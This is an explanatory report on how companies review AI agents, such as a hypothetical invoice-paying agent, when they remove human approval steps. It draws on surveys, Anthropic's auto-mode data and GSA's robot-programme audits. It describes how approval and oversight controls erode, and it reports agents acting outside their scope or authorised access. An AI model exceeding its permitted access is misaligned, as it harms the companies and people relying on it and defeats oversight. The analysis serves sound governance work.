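# Architecture and governance review when enterprise automation stops waiting for human approval

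## What changes when a workflow no longer needs approval

Enterprise automation uses software to do routine work across a company's systems, such as paying invoices, answering support requests or updating customer records. Older automation follows fixed rules, while newer systems use agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal. Companies usually begin with a pilot, a limited trial with few users, restricted data or close human supervision. They then move the workflow into production, where its actions affect real customers, money, records or systems. During the pilot, and often for some time afterwards, the workflow includes an approval step, where it waits for a person to permit the next action. When the company removes that step, the workflow enters unattended operation, in which people check its actions only after they take effect,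 if at all.

In large companies, an architecture board approves system designs against shared standards, a change advisory board assesses proposed changes to live systems, and a risk committee decides how much risk the company will accept. These bodies usually act only when there is a review trigger, a defined event that requires a team to seek review before going further. Removing an approval step does not obviously count as a trigger.

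### One invoice workflow in three stages

A hypothetical manufacturer receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month, worth about $10 million. It installs an agent that reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order and works out what the company owes. In the first stage, the agent drafts a payment and a clerk types it into the banking system. In the second, the agent can submit the payment itself, but the workflow stops until the clerk approves. In the third, the agent pays without waiting for approval, and the clerk looks through a list of payments the next morning.

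To get from drafting to paying, the company has to build something. The agent needs a connection to the banking system and a credential that lets it create payments. To get from paying with approval to paying alone, the company may have to build nothing. The agent already holds the credential. The pause is a box marked "require approval" on a configuration screen, or an amount above which a clerk must approve, and an administrator can clear the box or raise the amount in a minute. The model, the data and the vendor stay the same. (Some companies will find it harder. If the clerk's own login releases the money, someone must first give the agent that right, and the change becomes larger and easier to notice.)

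*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from the agent's capability and its surroundings. It describes how an imaginary research agent would behave at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools, computer and assignment each time. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. At the highest, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. This is a thought experiment with no measurements, but it shows that identical software can run under very different supervision.

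### Autonomy and action space

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, which is fixed by its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do next, including how often it needs a person's approval. IMDA's example is a software engineering agent. One version can browse the web and modify files but needs approval at each step, so it has a large action space and little autonomy. Another has more autonomy but a smaller action space, because it can search and read any files it chooses but cannot write to them or reach outside systems.

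In the invoice workflow, the connection to the bank widened the agent's action space. Clearing the approval box raises autonomy but doesn't change the action space, so an inventory of what the agent can technically do would be the same the day before and the day after.

IMDA sorts human involvement into four levels, adapted from the five in the Knight Institute essay by Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. IMDA has no separate consultant level, but its description of collaboration includes the consultant's power to pause the agent and ask for changes.

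| Human involvement (IMDA) | Nearest role (Feng and colleagues) | Invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Operator | Agent drafts; clerk enters every payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Collaborator, partly consultant | Agent pays once the clerk approves each payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approver | Agent pays small invoices alone; clerk approves those above a set amount |
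| Agent operates, human observes | Observer | Agent pays everything; clerk checks afterwards |

The third row is an intermediate stage missing from the three-stage account. A company that uses a payment limit can move gradually from the second row to the fourth by changing only that limit.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which ranks the risk of agents that companies build in-house, adopts the five Knight Institute levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. Dave Chatterjee gives a reason in *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an article for INFORMS, a professional society in operations research and analytics. Chatterjee argues that review gates, approval workflows and audit trails mostly date from a time when software made recommendations and a person acted on them. Without that person, the older controls lose the buffer that used to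 absorb mistakes.

There is a respectable case that an approval step can add little protection. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where a bored user approves whatever appears, and they point out that an agent which needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none. They also allow that people can make results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. The clerk in the invented example has roughly 190 invoices to approve each working day. If the clerk spends ten seconds on each, the approval step may have protected very little, and removing it would then do little harm. But the company cannot know that without a small review to count how many payments the clerk stopped and what they would have cost.

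### Going live and removing approval are separate events

Companies tend to focus their scrutiny on the start of production, for good reasons. TechTarget's trade-press article *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* describes pilots as cleaner and narrower than the business processes they imitate. In live use, an agent encounters bad data, unclear ownership and unmapped exceptions.

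The invoice workflow, however, goes into production at its second stage, where it makes real payments and a clerk approves each one. Suppose it launches in March, and in September, after six months without incident, the finance team removes the approval requirement. The March reviewer may well have accepted some weakness, such as a poor check for duplicate invoices, because the clerk would catch the resulting errors.

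A second review gate does not help if it also comes before launch. ISACA's *COBIT Resource Optimization Mapped to TOGAF's Architecture Review Board* describes a company whose board reviews a project at the design stage and again before deployment. Both reviews would fall before March. Pressure to remove approval may also come from outside the company. TechTarget reports that the software maker SAP is moving its customer-service agents from asking for approval to working while people monitor them. A cautious company might also remove some approvals before production, for example by letting the agent pay three trusted suppliers unattended during the pilot.

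### What architecture boards and change advisory boards look at

The standard reference for architecture boards is TOGAF, a framework for organising a company's systems, published by an industry consortium called The Open Group. An architecture review examines how a system is built and connected, what it may do, how it can fail and how it can be stopped. TOGAF's formal version is the compliance review, in which architects compare one project with the company's architectural criteria and business objectives. Its first aim is to catch errors early, while they are cheap to correct. Anyone with an interest in the business area can request a review. A lead architect selects questions from checklists, interviews the people on the project and writes a report, which the board and the internal customer sign off.

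The ninth edition places reviews at project initiation, initial design and major design changes, and allows ad hoc reviews. Companies normally require a review of every major project and another each year afterwards. The Open Group wants the main review to happen while the design is still taking shape, but by September the invoice project has been finished for half a year. Reviewers would eventually find the cleared box at the annual review, possibly after many thousands of payments.

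The current edition covers more kinds of change. The Open Group's *Architecture Governance*, a guide for people who lead architecture teams, says all change is subject to review against the target architecture, the agreed design that the company is working towards. It says architects should assess everyday operational change periodically, as well as project by project. In principle, that includes removing approval from the invoice workflow. If the target architecture contains a rule such as "a person releases every payment", the company can enforce the rule, grant relief for a limited time, or change the architecture. If there is no such rule, the finance team hasn't broken one. The guide says these choices belong to the stakeholders. The board makes sure that the architect consulted the right stakeholders and that they understood the uncertainty. In the invoice case, the finance director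 would decide, and the board would check that the director knew there was a decision to make.

Change advisory boards, whose effect on safety researchers dispute, work closer to the live system. Many companies take their vocabulary for this from ITIL, a body of guidance on IT service management, the day-to-day running of a company's technology. ITIL divides changes into three kinds:

- A standard change is routine and low-risk. Someone authorised the procedure once, and staff repeat it without asking again.
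- A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation, and the riskier ones go to the board.
- An emergency change, such as a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using, gets a fast decision from a small group, and some of the paperwork follows later.

Clearing the box could pass as a standard change, since administrators adjust settings all the time. If the finance team controls the screen and does not think of it as technology, the change might not enter the process at all. Even as a normal change, it could look harmless to a board that worries about outages, because ticking the box again restores the setting. But reversing the change does not recover money paid out in the meantime.

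### The usual review triggers

Companies write their own triggers for review, but the common ones are a new system, a new vendor, a new kind of data, and project spending above some threshold.

| Review trigger | When the agent starts paying with approval | When it starts paying alone |
|---|---|---|
| New system or connection | Yes, the link to the bank | No |
| New vendor | Perhaps, if another firm supplies the link | No |
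| New data | Perhaps, if the agent can now see account balances | No |
| Project spending | Perhaps, depending on the cost of the link | No |

The spending trigger is the oddest of these because it measures what a project costs, not what the workflow can spend. Clearing the approval box costs nothing and lets the agent spend $10 million a month. A trigger based on project size misses this change too. The University of Ottawa's Architecture Review Board, for example, decides on large-scale digital initiatives and approves exceptions to the university's architecture strategy. Changing a setting is not a large-scale initiative, and it is an exception only if the strategy covers it.

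TOGAF's "major design changes" is the most promising trigger for a review, but the person who decides whether a change is major is usually on the team that wants it. An older TOGAF scheme would not lead them to call it major. It links simplifying changes with reducing investment, incremental changes with getting more value from existing investment, and re-architecting with new investment. Removing a clerk's approval saves labour on a system the company has already paid for, so it would count as a simplifying or incremental change.

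This problem takes little effort to fix. In *Agents, Architecture, & Amnesia*, Tracy Bannon, a software architect at the research organisation MITRE, recommends that teams record each important design decision, the alternatives they considered, and the event that should prompt them to review it. If the manufacturer's March record had said "we accept the weak duplicate check because a clerk approves every payment", the September change would have been a trigger to review that decision. IMDA goes further and lists adjustments to autonomy among the changes that may need a full governance review.

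### What a review should ask at the last stage

Reviewers should check permissions first, because human approval may have masked access that was granted carelessly. A credential that can pay anyone any amount is tolerable while a person checks each payment. Before the agent makes payments without approval, reviewers should ask whether it could work with narrower permissions, such as paying only known suppliers, up to a daily limit that the bank enforces. IMDA prefers hard limits like these to written instructions telling the agent what to avoid.

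The harder an action is to undo, the more the other changes matter. IMDA gives payments, permanent deletion and sending messages as examples of irreversible actions that call for human approval. A company can sometimes recall a transfer, depending on the receiving bank and how quickly the company acts. The review might therefore end in a compromise, such as holding payments for four hours before release or still requiring approval for first payments to a new supplier.

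The clerk also limited how fast the agent could pay invoices, probably without anyone intending it. At 190 approvals a day, a fault that duplicates invoices does a day's damage before somebody has a chance to notice. Without the clerk, the agent could pay the whole month's invoices twice overnight. The Open Group warns that some designs will not withstand a tenfold increase in scale, and that a system's operating context may change while its specification does not. Both warnings apply to the third stage, so reviewers need to know how much payment volume the bank connection, the ledger and the company's cash balance can handle.

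Other systems may depend on the approval too. When the clerk approves a payment, the ledger records it as approved, the treasury team updates its cash forecast, and the supplier gets a notice. If the agent now sets the same "approved" marker, every downstream system will still handle the payment as if a person had reviewed it.

The log also needs to change, because it used to record the clerk as the approver. It should now show which agent acted, under whose authority, on which invoice and why, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened when something goes wrong.

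When a workflow no longer needs approval, someone still has to be able to stop it. For Feng and colleagues, the off-switch is the only control left to the user at the observer level, so it matters whether the switch halts only new payments or also those already waiting at the bank. In the INFORMS article, Chatterjee complains of kill switches that exist on paper but that nobody has tried under realistic conditions, and recommends drills that measure how long a shutdown takes. A drill will also expose two vacant roles for which the clerk used to be the obvious candidate. A named person must have the authority to stop the agent if it malfunctions, even at two in the morning, and that person or another must answer for the payments it has made.

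### Autonomy creep

Clearing the approval box is a single event with a date. Autonomy creep, Chatterjee's term for the piecemeal widening of an agent's permissions without a review of their total effect, is harder to catch. Despite its name, it is mostly growth in what this report calls the action space. It is most harmful when autonomy is also rising.

Suppose the manufacturer never clears the box and keeps a payment limit instead. In October, it lets the agent correct suppliers' bank details because the clerks are tired of doing it. In December, it gives the agent access to a shared mailbox to chase missing invoices. In February, it raises the limit below which the agent can pay without approval from $500 to $20,000. Each change is small and sensible and could pass as routine, but nobody has proposed or approved their combined effect. Together, they may let a stranger who emails a convincing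 notice of new bank details redirect a $20,000 payment without any employee seeing it.

Chatterjee argues from professional judgement and gives no figures on how common this is, but the mechanism needs only that reviewers assess changes one at a time. Feng and colleagues propose assessing changes together through an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its tools and its environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, though renewal would be quick for a minor change. A company could do much the same internally with a one-page record of the agent, its permissions and its payment limit, and a rule that a change to any one of them means reviewing the others again.

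## What surveys show about company practice

During 2026, software vendors, consultancies and industry groups asked thousands of managers how much freedom their companies give AI. As far as the published results show, none of them asked the question that the invoice workflow raises, which is whether removing an approval step triggers a review. The surveys give a rough idea of how many companies run AI without routine approval, and of what reviews those companies say they have. Anthropic, an AI developer, has also measured what people do when they can switch approval off themselves.

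### How many companies let AI act alone

The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the largest of these surveys for the technology consultancy Avanade. In August and September 2026, it interviewed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports how many said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The share ranged from 54% for standalone generative tools, which write text or code, to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. It was 56% each for predictive analytics, language processing and robotic process automation.

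That headline figure combines two different answers. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy*, which covers the same survey, gives the split for generative AI. Across all markets, 19% said it completes defined processes from end to end without routine approval, and 29% said it needs explicit approval before it acts. Subtracting the 19% from the headline figure leaves about 35% who chose the milder answer, that AI acts within rules without routine review. An invoice agent that pays only small bills on its own would probably belong with the 35%, and one that pays every bill on its own with the 19%.

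The categories are also loose. Robotic process automation is software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying figures from one form to another, without needing human judgement at each one. A manager's statement that it runs without approval is therefore weak evidence about agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In it, 53% of respondents said their organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks while people review riskier actions. Another 24% said their organisations keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. The consultancy Deloitte found that 35% of its respondents limit AI to low-risk, reversible actions, about 34% allow it no autonomy, and 12% let it run end to end while people audit the outcomes.

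HFS Research surveyed 505 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, for *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a report produced with the technology company Altimetrik. The report sorts their use of AI into five levels of autonomy. Only 7% reported high autonomy in critical workflows, and 20% reported partial autonomy in select processes.

| Survey | AI acts alone in at least some work | AI acts alone at the highest level offered |
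|---|---|---|
| Avanade, generative AI only | 54% | 19% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 66% | 13% |
| Deloitte | about 66% | 12% |
| HFS Research | 27% | 7% |

The figures in the right-hand column are fairly consistent for surveys worded so differently, ranging from about one company in fourteen to one in five. Those in the middle column, which adds the milder answers to the strongest, depend much more on the answer options each survey offered. Another 31% of the HFS respondents said AI automates defined tasks "with human oversight". Some of them may only check the work afterwards, in which case the AI runs unattended.

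A second HFS survey, for the outsourcing company Genpact, found that nearly 80% of organisations still run agents in supervised modes, with people keeping final approval over most actions, according to Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, yet 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without a person approving it. Most of them seem to want AI to propose work and people to oversee the important decisions.

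For its February 2026 poll of 500 US technology leaders, the consultancy EY defined autonomous AI as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human capability. An agent doesn't need to meet that definition to pay invoices without human approval. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) also reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight. But approval there appears to mean permission to run the initiative, which is separate from whether the system has a human approval step.

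Respondents' roles also matter. Avanade surveyed business managers about their own teams, while the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed IT and security staff. In the survey of IT operations, the specialists who run the systems favoured supervision more than their leaders did. IDM's *Australia Trails Singapore on AI Maturity, Study Finds* reports a similar divide in Australia, where half of top executives were prepared to delegate more to AI than their governance frameworks allow, against 39% of the managers below them. A rule that lets senior sponsors decide when to drop an approval step may therefore give the decision to the people most eager to drop it.

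### The reviews companies say they have

The nearest thing to evidence on what triggers a review is a survey of 1,500 IT professionals in six countries by Ivanti, which sells IT management software. *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 65% of organisations have a process for reviewing AI risks, 59% have a policy on how to assess and approve new AI solutions, and 49% have a body that oversees AI. A policy on new solutions may not cover changes to existing ones, such as the manufacturer's invoice agent, which is six months old when the company clears the approval box in September.

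Companies also do not reliably follow the AI policies they have. Only 24% of employees at companies with AI policies told Ivanti that people follow them very consistently. Of the IT professionals, 47% reported AI restarting services or processes autonomously, and 46% reported it applying patches or fixes. Ivanti recommends that companies write down, for each workflow, what AI may do alone and what a person must validate. If a company later removed an approval step, the change would at least be visible as an edit to that list.

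The Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), finds that 68% of companies review permissions and 59% monitor periodically. A permission review would miss the cleared approval box because the agent's bank credential hasn't changed. Periodic monitoring is more likely to catch the change, but only after the agent has been making payments without human approval for a while.

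Enterprise Management Associates, an IT research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Cequence Security, which sponsored the survey, reports in *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* that 34% check an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action. The rest mostly rely on standing permissions or periodic reviews.

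Authorisation here means checking whether the agent has the right to do something, which software can do in milliseconds without asking anybody. The 34% is therefore not the share of companies with an approval step. A company could check every payment against a list of permitted suppliers without involving a clerk, or involve a clerk every time without checking the agent's rights. With 202 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points.

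Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) gives a comparable figure, with 23% of respondents saying they enforce AI security at the point of action. It also reports that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which most companies keep people involved, since a clerk who approves a payment knows about it beforehand. Perhaps the respondents were thinking of security monitoring rather than approvals.

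OneTrust, which sells governance software, asked about policy on agents more broadly. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports that 47% of respondents' organisations encourage the use of agents with defined governance, oversight and controls in place. Another 40% encourage it while governance and controls are still developing. Governance, risk or review requirements slowed, paused or complicated agentic workflows more often than any other type of AI project. So companies do review agents, and the reviews have some effect. OneTrust's figures don't separate reviews before launch from reviews held when a company removes human approval.

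Some companies add reviews after an AI incident. Among companies that had suffered one, OneTrust found that training was the most common remedy, followed by formal review and approval processes. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* reports that, according to the research firm Gartner, companies often find governance gaps only after incidents in production. Gartner recommends separate controls for agents that act with approval and agents that act alone, with continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and automatic stops for those acting alone. Under this scheme, removing an approval step would move an agent into a stricter class. The scheme is Gartner's advice and does not show what companies actually do.

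*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a classification tree at the Brazilian bank Bradesco. The bank classifies projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. Because Bradesco classifies projects before they start, it would catch a later change only if someone classified the project again.

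Bradesco's tree appears in a study by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. Some of those organisations still use review processes built for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. AWS recommends starting with human approval, widening autonomy as the agent proves reliable, and keeping the option to narrow it again. A company following this advice still needs someone to decide when the agent is reliable enough to act without approval.

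When HFS asked executives for the top three ways their companies build trust in AI, 53% named human-in-the-loop processes and 22% named ethical or risk committees. HFS calls human-in-the-loop processes the "primary" mechanism, which overstates an answer chosen from a top-three list. Only 18% said their leaders and teams can clearly see how the AI arrives at its decisions, so many companies may be relying on approvers who cannot judge what they approve. That weakens the case for keeping human approval, but a company that drops it would still lose the safeguard executives named most often.

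Managers want review to be both faster and better. In Avanade's survey, 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 87% said AI initiatives need faster authorisation to stay competitive. Almost any manager would agree that a process could be better, so the first figure is weak evidence of how bad existing processes are. Among companies with revenue of up to $5 billion, 90% wanted better control, compared with 70% of larger companies, which may already have more controls in place.

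### Incidents, sponsors and self-reporting

EMA's most quoted result, as TechInformed words it, is that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. More than half of those cases were near misses. According to Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026), 29% of respondents reported measurable impact and 35.6% caught the problem before it caused material harm.

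Incident rates vary across other surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65% of respondents had at least one agent-related incident in the past year, while a separate study by the same group put security incidents involving agents at 47%. Nearly half of OneTrust's respondents reported unapproved actions by AI systems or agents. A survey by the software company AvePoint, reported by IDM, put agent-related breaches at 88.4%. The definitions clearly differ, and none of these results compares companies that have approval steps with companies that don't, so they can't show how many incidents a human approver would have stopped.

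In EMA's survey, only 32.2% of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. In the invoice case, a delay of hours may be tolerable while a clerk approves each payment, but not once the agent can pay a month's invoices twice in one night.

Most of the sponsors sell something that the results make look necessary. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the first Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write its questionnaire. In Global Security Mag, Cequence's co-founder Shreyans Mehta calls the gap in EMA's results "the exact blind spot Cequence is built to close". These interests help explain the choice of questions, though they don't make the numbers false. A company that sells permission checks will want to ask about them, and has less reason to ask what an architecture board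 does when a finance team changes a setting.

Respondents may also be poor judges of their own companies. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access for the job. AvePoint found that 72% of those "very confident" they could prevent unauthorised AI-related access to data had suffered such an incident within a year. O'Bannon's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) reports that the audit firm Schellman found a similar mismatch, with only 27% ready by its measure.

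Survey respondents could overstate or understate how much their AI does alone. Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?* reports that 79.6% of the Brazilian managers in Avanade's survey thought their company presented itself as more mature in AI than it was. Managers under that kind of pressure might exaggerate their AI's autonomy. Respondents also can't report the autonomy of agents they don't know about, and 82% of those in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

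### What users do when they can switch approval off

Anthropic has better evidence on how often users let a coding agent act without their approval, because it can see how people use the one it sells, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

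Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, and notes that some users may have needed time to set the product up as they liked. There may also be a selection effect, since people who dislike working with an agent could give up long before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agents run longer, argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The best objection is that somebody has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. A programmer at a screen can do that, but if the invoice agent pays overnight and the clerk reads a list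 in the morning, nobody is there to stop it. Software is also easier to test before release than many other kinds of work, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The same study examined 998,481 agent actions by customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and it treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. It also warns that customers may review work later in ways it cannot see.

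By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that many approvals were reflexive. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. When the agent presented a whole plan, however, users rejected it 39% of the time. People may think more about one large decision than about a hundred small ones, which suggests that a company could replace some approval steps with fewer, better ones.

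Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so employees might do better. Still, the decline over a session suggests that a clerk who reviews 190 invoices a day may catch fewer problems as the day goes on.

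These results support replacing weak human approval with a good automated check, but they don't settle who should make that choice for a company. When each programmer controls the setting, there are hundreds of separate approval steps instead of the manufacturer's one, and no project team has a change to submit for review. A company can also control the setting centrally. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used managed settings to make auto mode, in which the classifier replaces the user's approvals, the default for all 550 employees. A review board could at least examine a company-wide decision like this.

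The vendor can also change whether a tool waits for approval by default. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. Anthropic initially kept auto mode optional for enterprise customers and promised to email their administrators before making it the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If a company accepts the new default, that email may be its only warning that an approval step is about to disappear, and the administrator would have to recognise that the architecture board should consider the change.

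## Unattended software robots in the US government

Organisations faced a similar decision before AI agents existed, with robotic process automation (RPA), in which software robots repeat a person's clicks and keystrokes. Office workers often began by running a robot on their own computers and watching it work. Later, their employers let robots run unattended on a server, at night if necessary. The US government documented this change well in public, especially at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. GSA published its rules for robots, and its inspector general checked whether staff followed them.

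GSA began using robots in 2018. By December 2022 it had 119 in use and had retired another 24. It also founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice, through which federal agencies share advice on robots. The community's *RPA Program Playbook* (2020) explains how an agency can go from a first pilot to a large programme, but is not binding.

### Attended and unattended robots

A worker starts an attended robot and stays nearby while it runs. The robot uses the worker's login, so it can reach only what the worker can reach. An unattended robot starts on a schedule or in response to an event, and it runs under its own account. Attending a robot is a looser form of control than the approval step in the invoice workflow, because the worker can watch and intervene without approving every action.

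The playbook recommends attended robots on ordinary desktop computers for pilots, because they are cheap, quick to set up and need no new accounts. It also warns that an agency will struggle to enforce controls on software spread across individual laptops. Larger programmes move to an enterprise platform, where administrators schedule and monitor all the robots centrally. The playbook lists having to obtain a full security authorisation as one of that platform's disadvantages.

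Unattended robots were attractive because they could work longer hours. According to Federal News Network, a robot that needs an on-duty employee to supervise it works eight hours a day, while an unattended one can work 24.

### What an unattended robot needed

Unattended robots no longer use a worker's login, so they need their own identities. Federal policy requires agencies to make the identities of automated tools auditable and distinguishable from people's. Under GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), unattended robots use "non-person entity" accounts, and separate software stores and regularly changes their passwords. Robots that need the same permissions may share an account, but a robot that needs more than a standard user's permissions must have a separate account.

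The playbook applies separation-of-duties rules to robots as well as people. In its example, the same employee should not be able to enter, approve and pay an invoice. The manufacturer's agent might break that rule at its third stage, when it works out what the company owes and then pays it.

GSA requires security authorisation for every robot, attended or unattended, before it goes into production. The project team submits a description of the process, a privacy assessment and a narrated video of the robot at work. A questionnaire then classifies the robot as simple or complex. A security officer can approve a simple robot, but a complex one also needs approval from a more senior security manager and the owners of every system it will use. If a complex robot is unattended and has its own account, reviewers use the video to check which permissions it needs.

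Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot runs unattended. Under GSA's 2023 policy, only attended robots have a custodian, the employee who runs the robot and signs rules of behaviour. An unattended robot still has a business process owner and a platform administrator, but the policy assigns neither of them to watch each run. The Federal CISO Council and GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), which covers software that uses AI or makes its own decisions, proposes two named people for all but the lowest-risk systems. A sponsor, who must be a federal employee, answers for compliance, and a custodian tracks inputs and outputs. Both must reconfirm their responsibility every year, or every six months for the riskiest systems.

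Because nobody watches an unattended robot as it runs, the agency also needed a way to monitor it. The RPA playbook describes a central log of every transaction, with alerts for abnormal activity. GSA asks developers of unattended robots to record, where practical, the expected running time, frequency and average number of files read and written. If somebody compares these figures with the robot's actual activity, a sudden tenfold increase in the number of files it reads should stand out.

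### A trigger for ending supervision

*Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), by the Federal RPA Community of Practice, lists moving from attended to unattended operation as a change that needs approval. The process owner submits a request, and the office in charge of the robot programme decides. Agencies don't have to follow this guidance, but it explicitly calls for a review where TOGAF and ITIL leave the need for one to somebody's judgement.

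GSA's binding policy has a narrower requirement, which applies to attended robots that GSA approved under the 2019 rules. Before moving one to the enterprise platform, the team must resubmit the original request with a new questionnaire. For other robots, GSA relies on a general rule that any change to a robot's approved "security posture" requires a new review. Moving a robot to a new account on a new platform would probably count as such a change.

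The *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* assigns points based on the level of supervision. The manufacturer's invoice agent would score roughly as follows, assuming the invoices contain no personal data.

| Factor | Clerk approves each payment | Agent pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attended or unattended | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary operational data | 5 | 5 |
| Internal and external networks | 10 | 10 |
| Output affects outside organisations | 25 | 25 |
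| Standard account | 10 | 10 |
| Acts after human review, or without it | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 55 (moderate) | 70 (high) |

At the high level, the agent would need an ethics review every year and a code review after any change to its code. The moderate level requires a code review only after major changes.

But the result depends on whether a clerk who approves payments from a list is "attending" the agent. The playbook defines attendance as constant supervision, so a strict reader would call the agent unattended from the start. Removing the approval step would then raise its score by only five points, from 65 to 70, and it would be high-risk throughout. Access to personal data, by comparison, adds 55 points. Apart from periodic checks, the playbook calls for new scrutiny mainly when code changes, and clearing a box on a configuration screen may not count as a code change.

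### What the auditors found

GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its independent watchdog, has audited the robot programme twice. The first audit, published in November 2023, examined the working hours that the robots supposedly saved. The second, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (August 2024), examined the programme's security, with fieldwork that began in October 2022.

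The security auditors compared the programme's practice with its March 2020 security policy. They examined access records for all 24 retired robots, then picked 20 active robots and read the security plans of the 16 systems those robots used. A security plan describes how a system's controls protect it, and GSA's policy required the plans to cover robots. GSA revised the policy in February 2023, during the audit.

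| Rule in the 2020 policy | What the auditors found | The 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor each robot against a baseline and raise an alert if it handles more data than authorised | The programme never developed the ability | No monitoring requirement; developers describe expected behaviour where practical |
| Custodians review activity logs every week | Custodians never had access to the logs | No such rule |
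| Review each robot's security controls and activities every year | The programme did not complete the reviews | Annual review of privacy paperwork; approvals expire with the platform's authorisation |
| Security plans describe how robots use each system | None of the 16 plans complied, and seven did not mention robots | "Suggested actions" |

The annual review was the most important of these rules for a robot whose supervision had changed. It was meant to decide whether each robot should stay in use, and it could have caught a change that nobody had submitted for approval. The 2023 policy still has the heading "Bot Annual Review", which could mislead a reader who doesn't compare the text beneath it with the old rule.

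Ten of the 16 security plans also failed to list and authorise the non-person accounts that unattended robots depend on, so the owners of those systems lacked a full record of which software could log in.

GSA also failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of the 56 custodians of retired robots. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a robot that had handled sensitive personal information. The 13 developers of the retired robots never lost access. The programme's director told the auditors that when the programme began, nobody had considered how to retire robots.

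### Why GSA dropped the rules

Programme staff told the auditors that many of the security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. GSA's chief information security officer approved the version without them. The auditors objected that management had weakened controls in response to the audit without first fully assessing which controls the programme needed.

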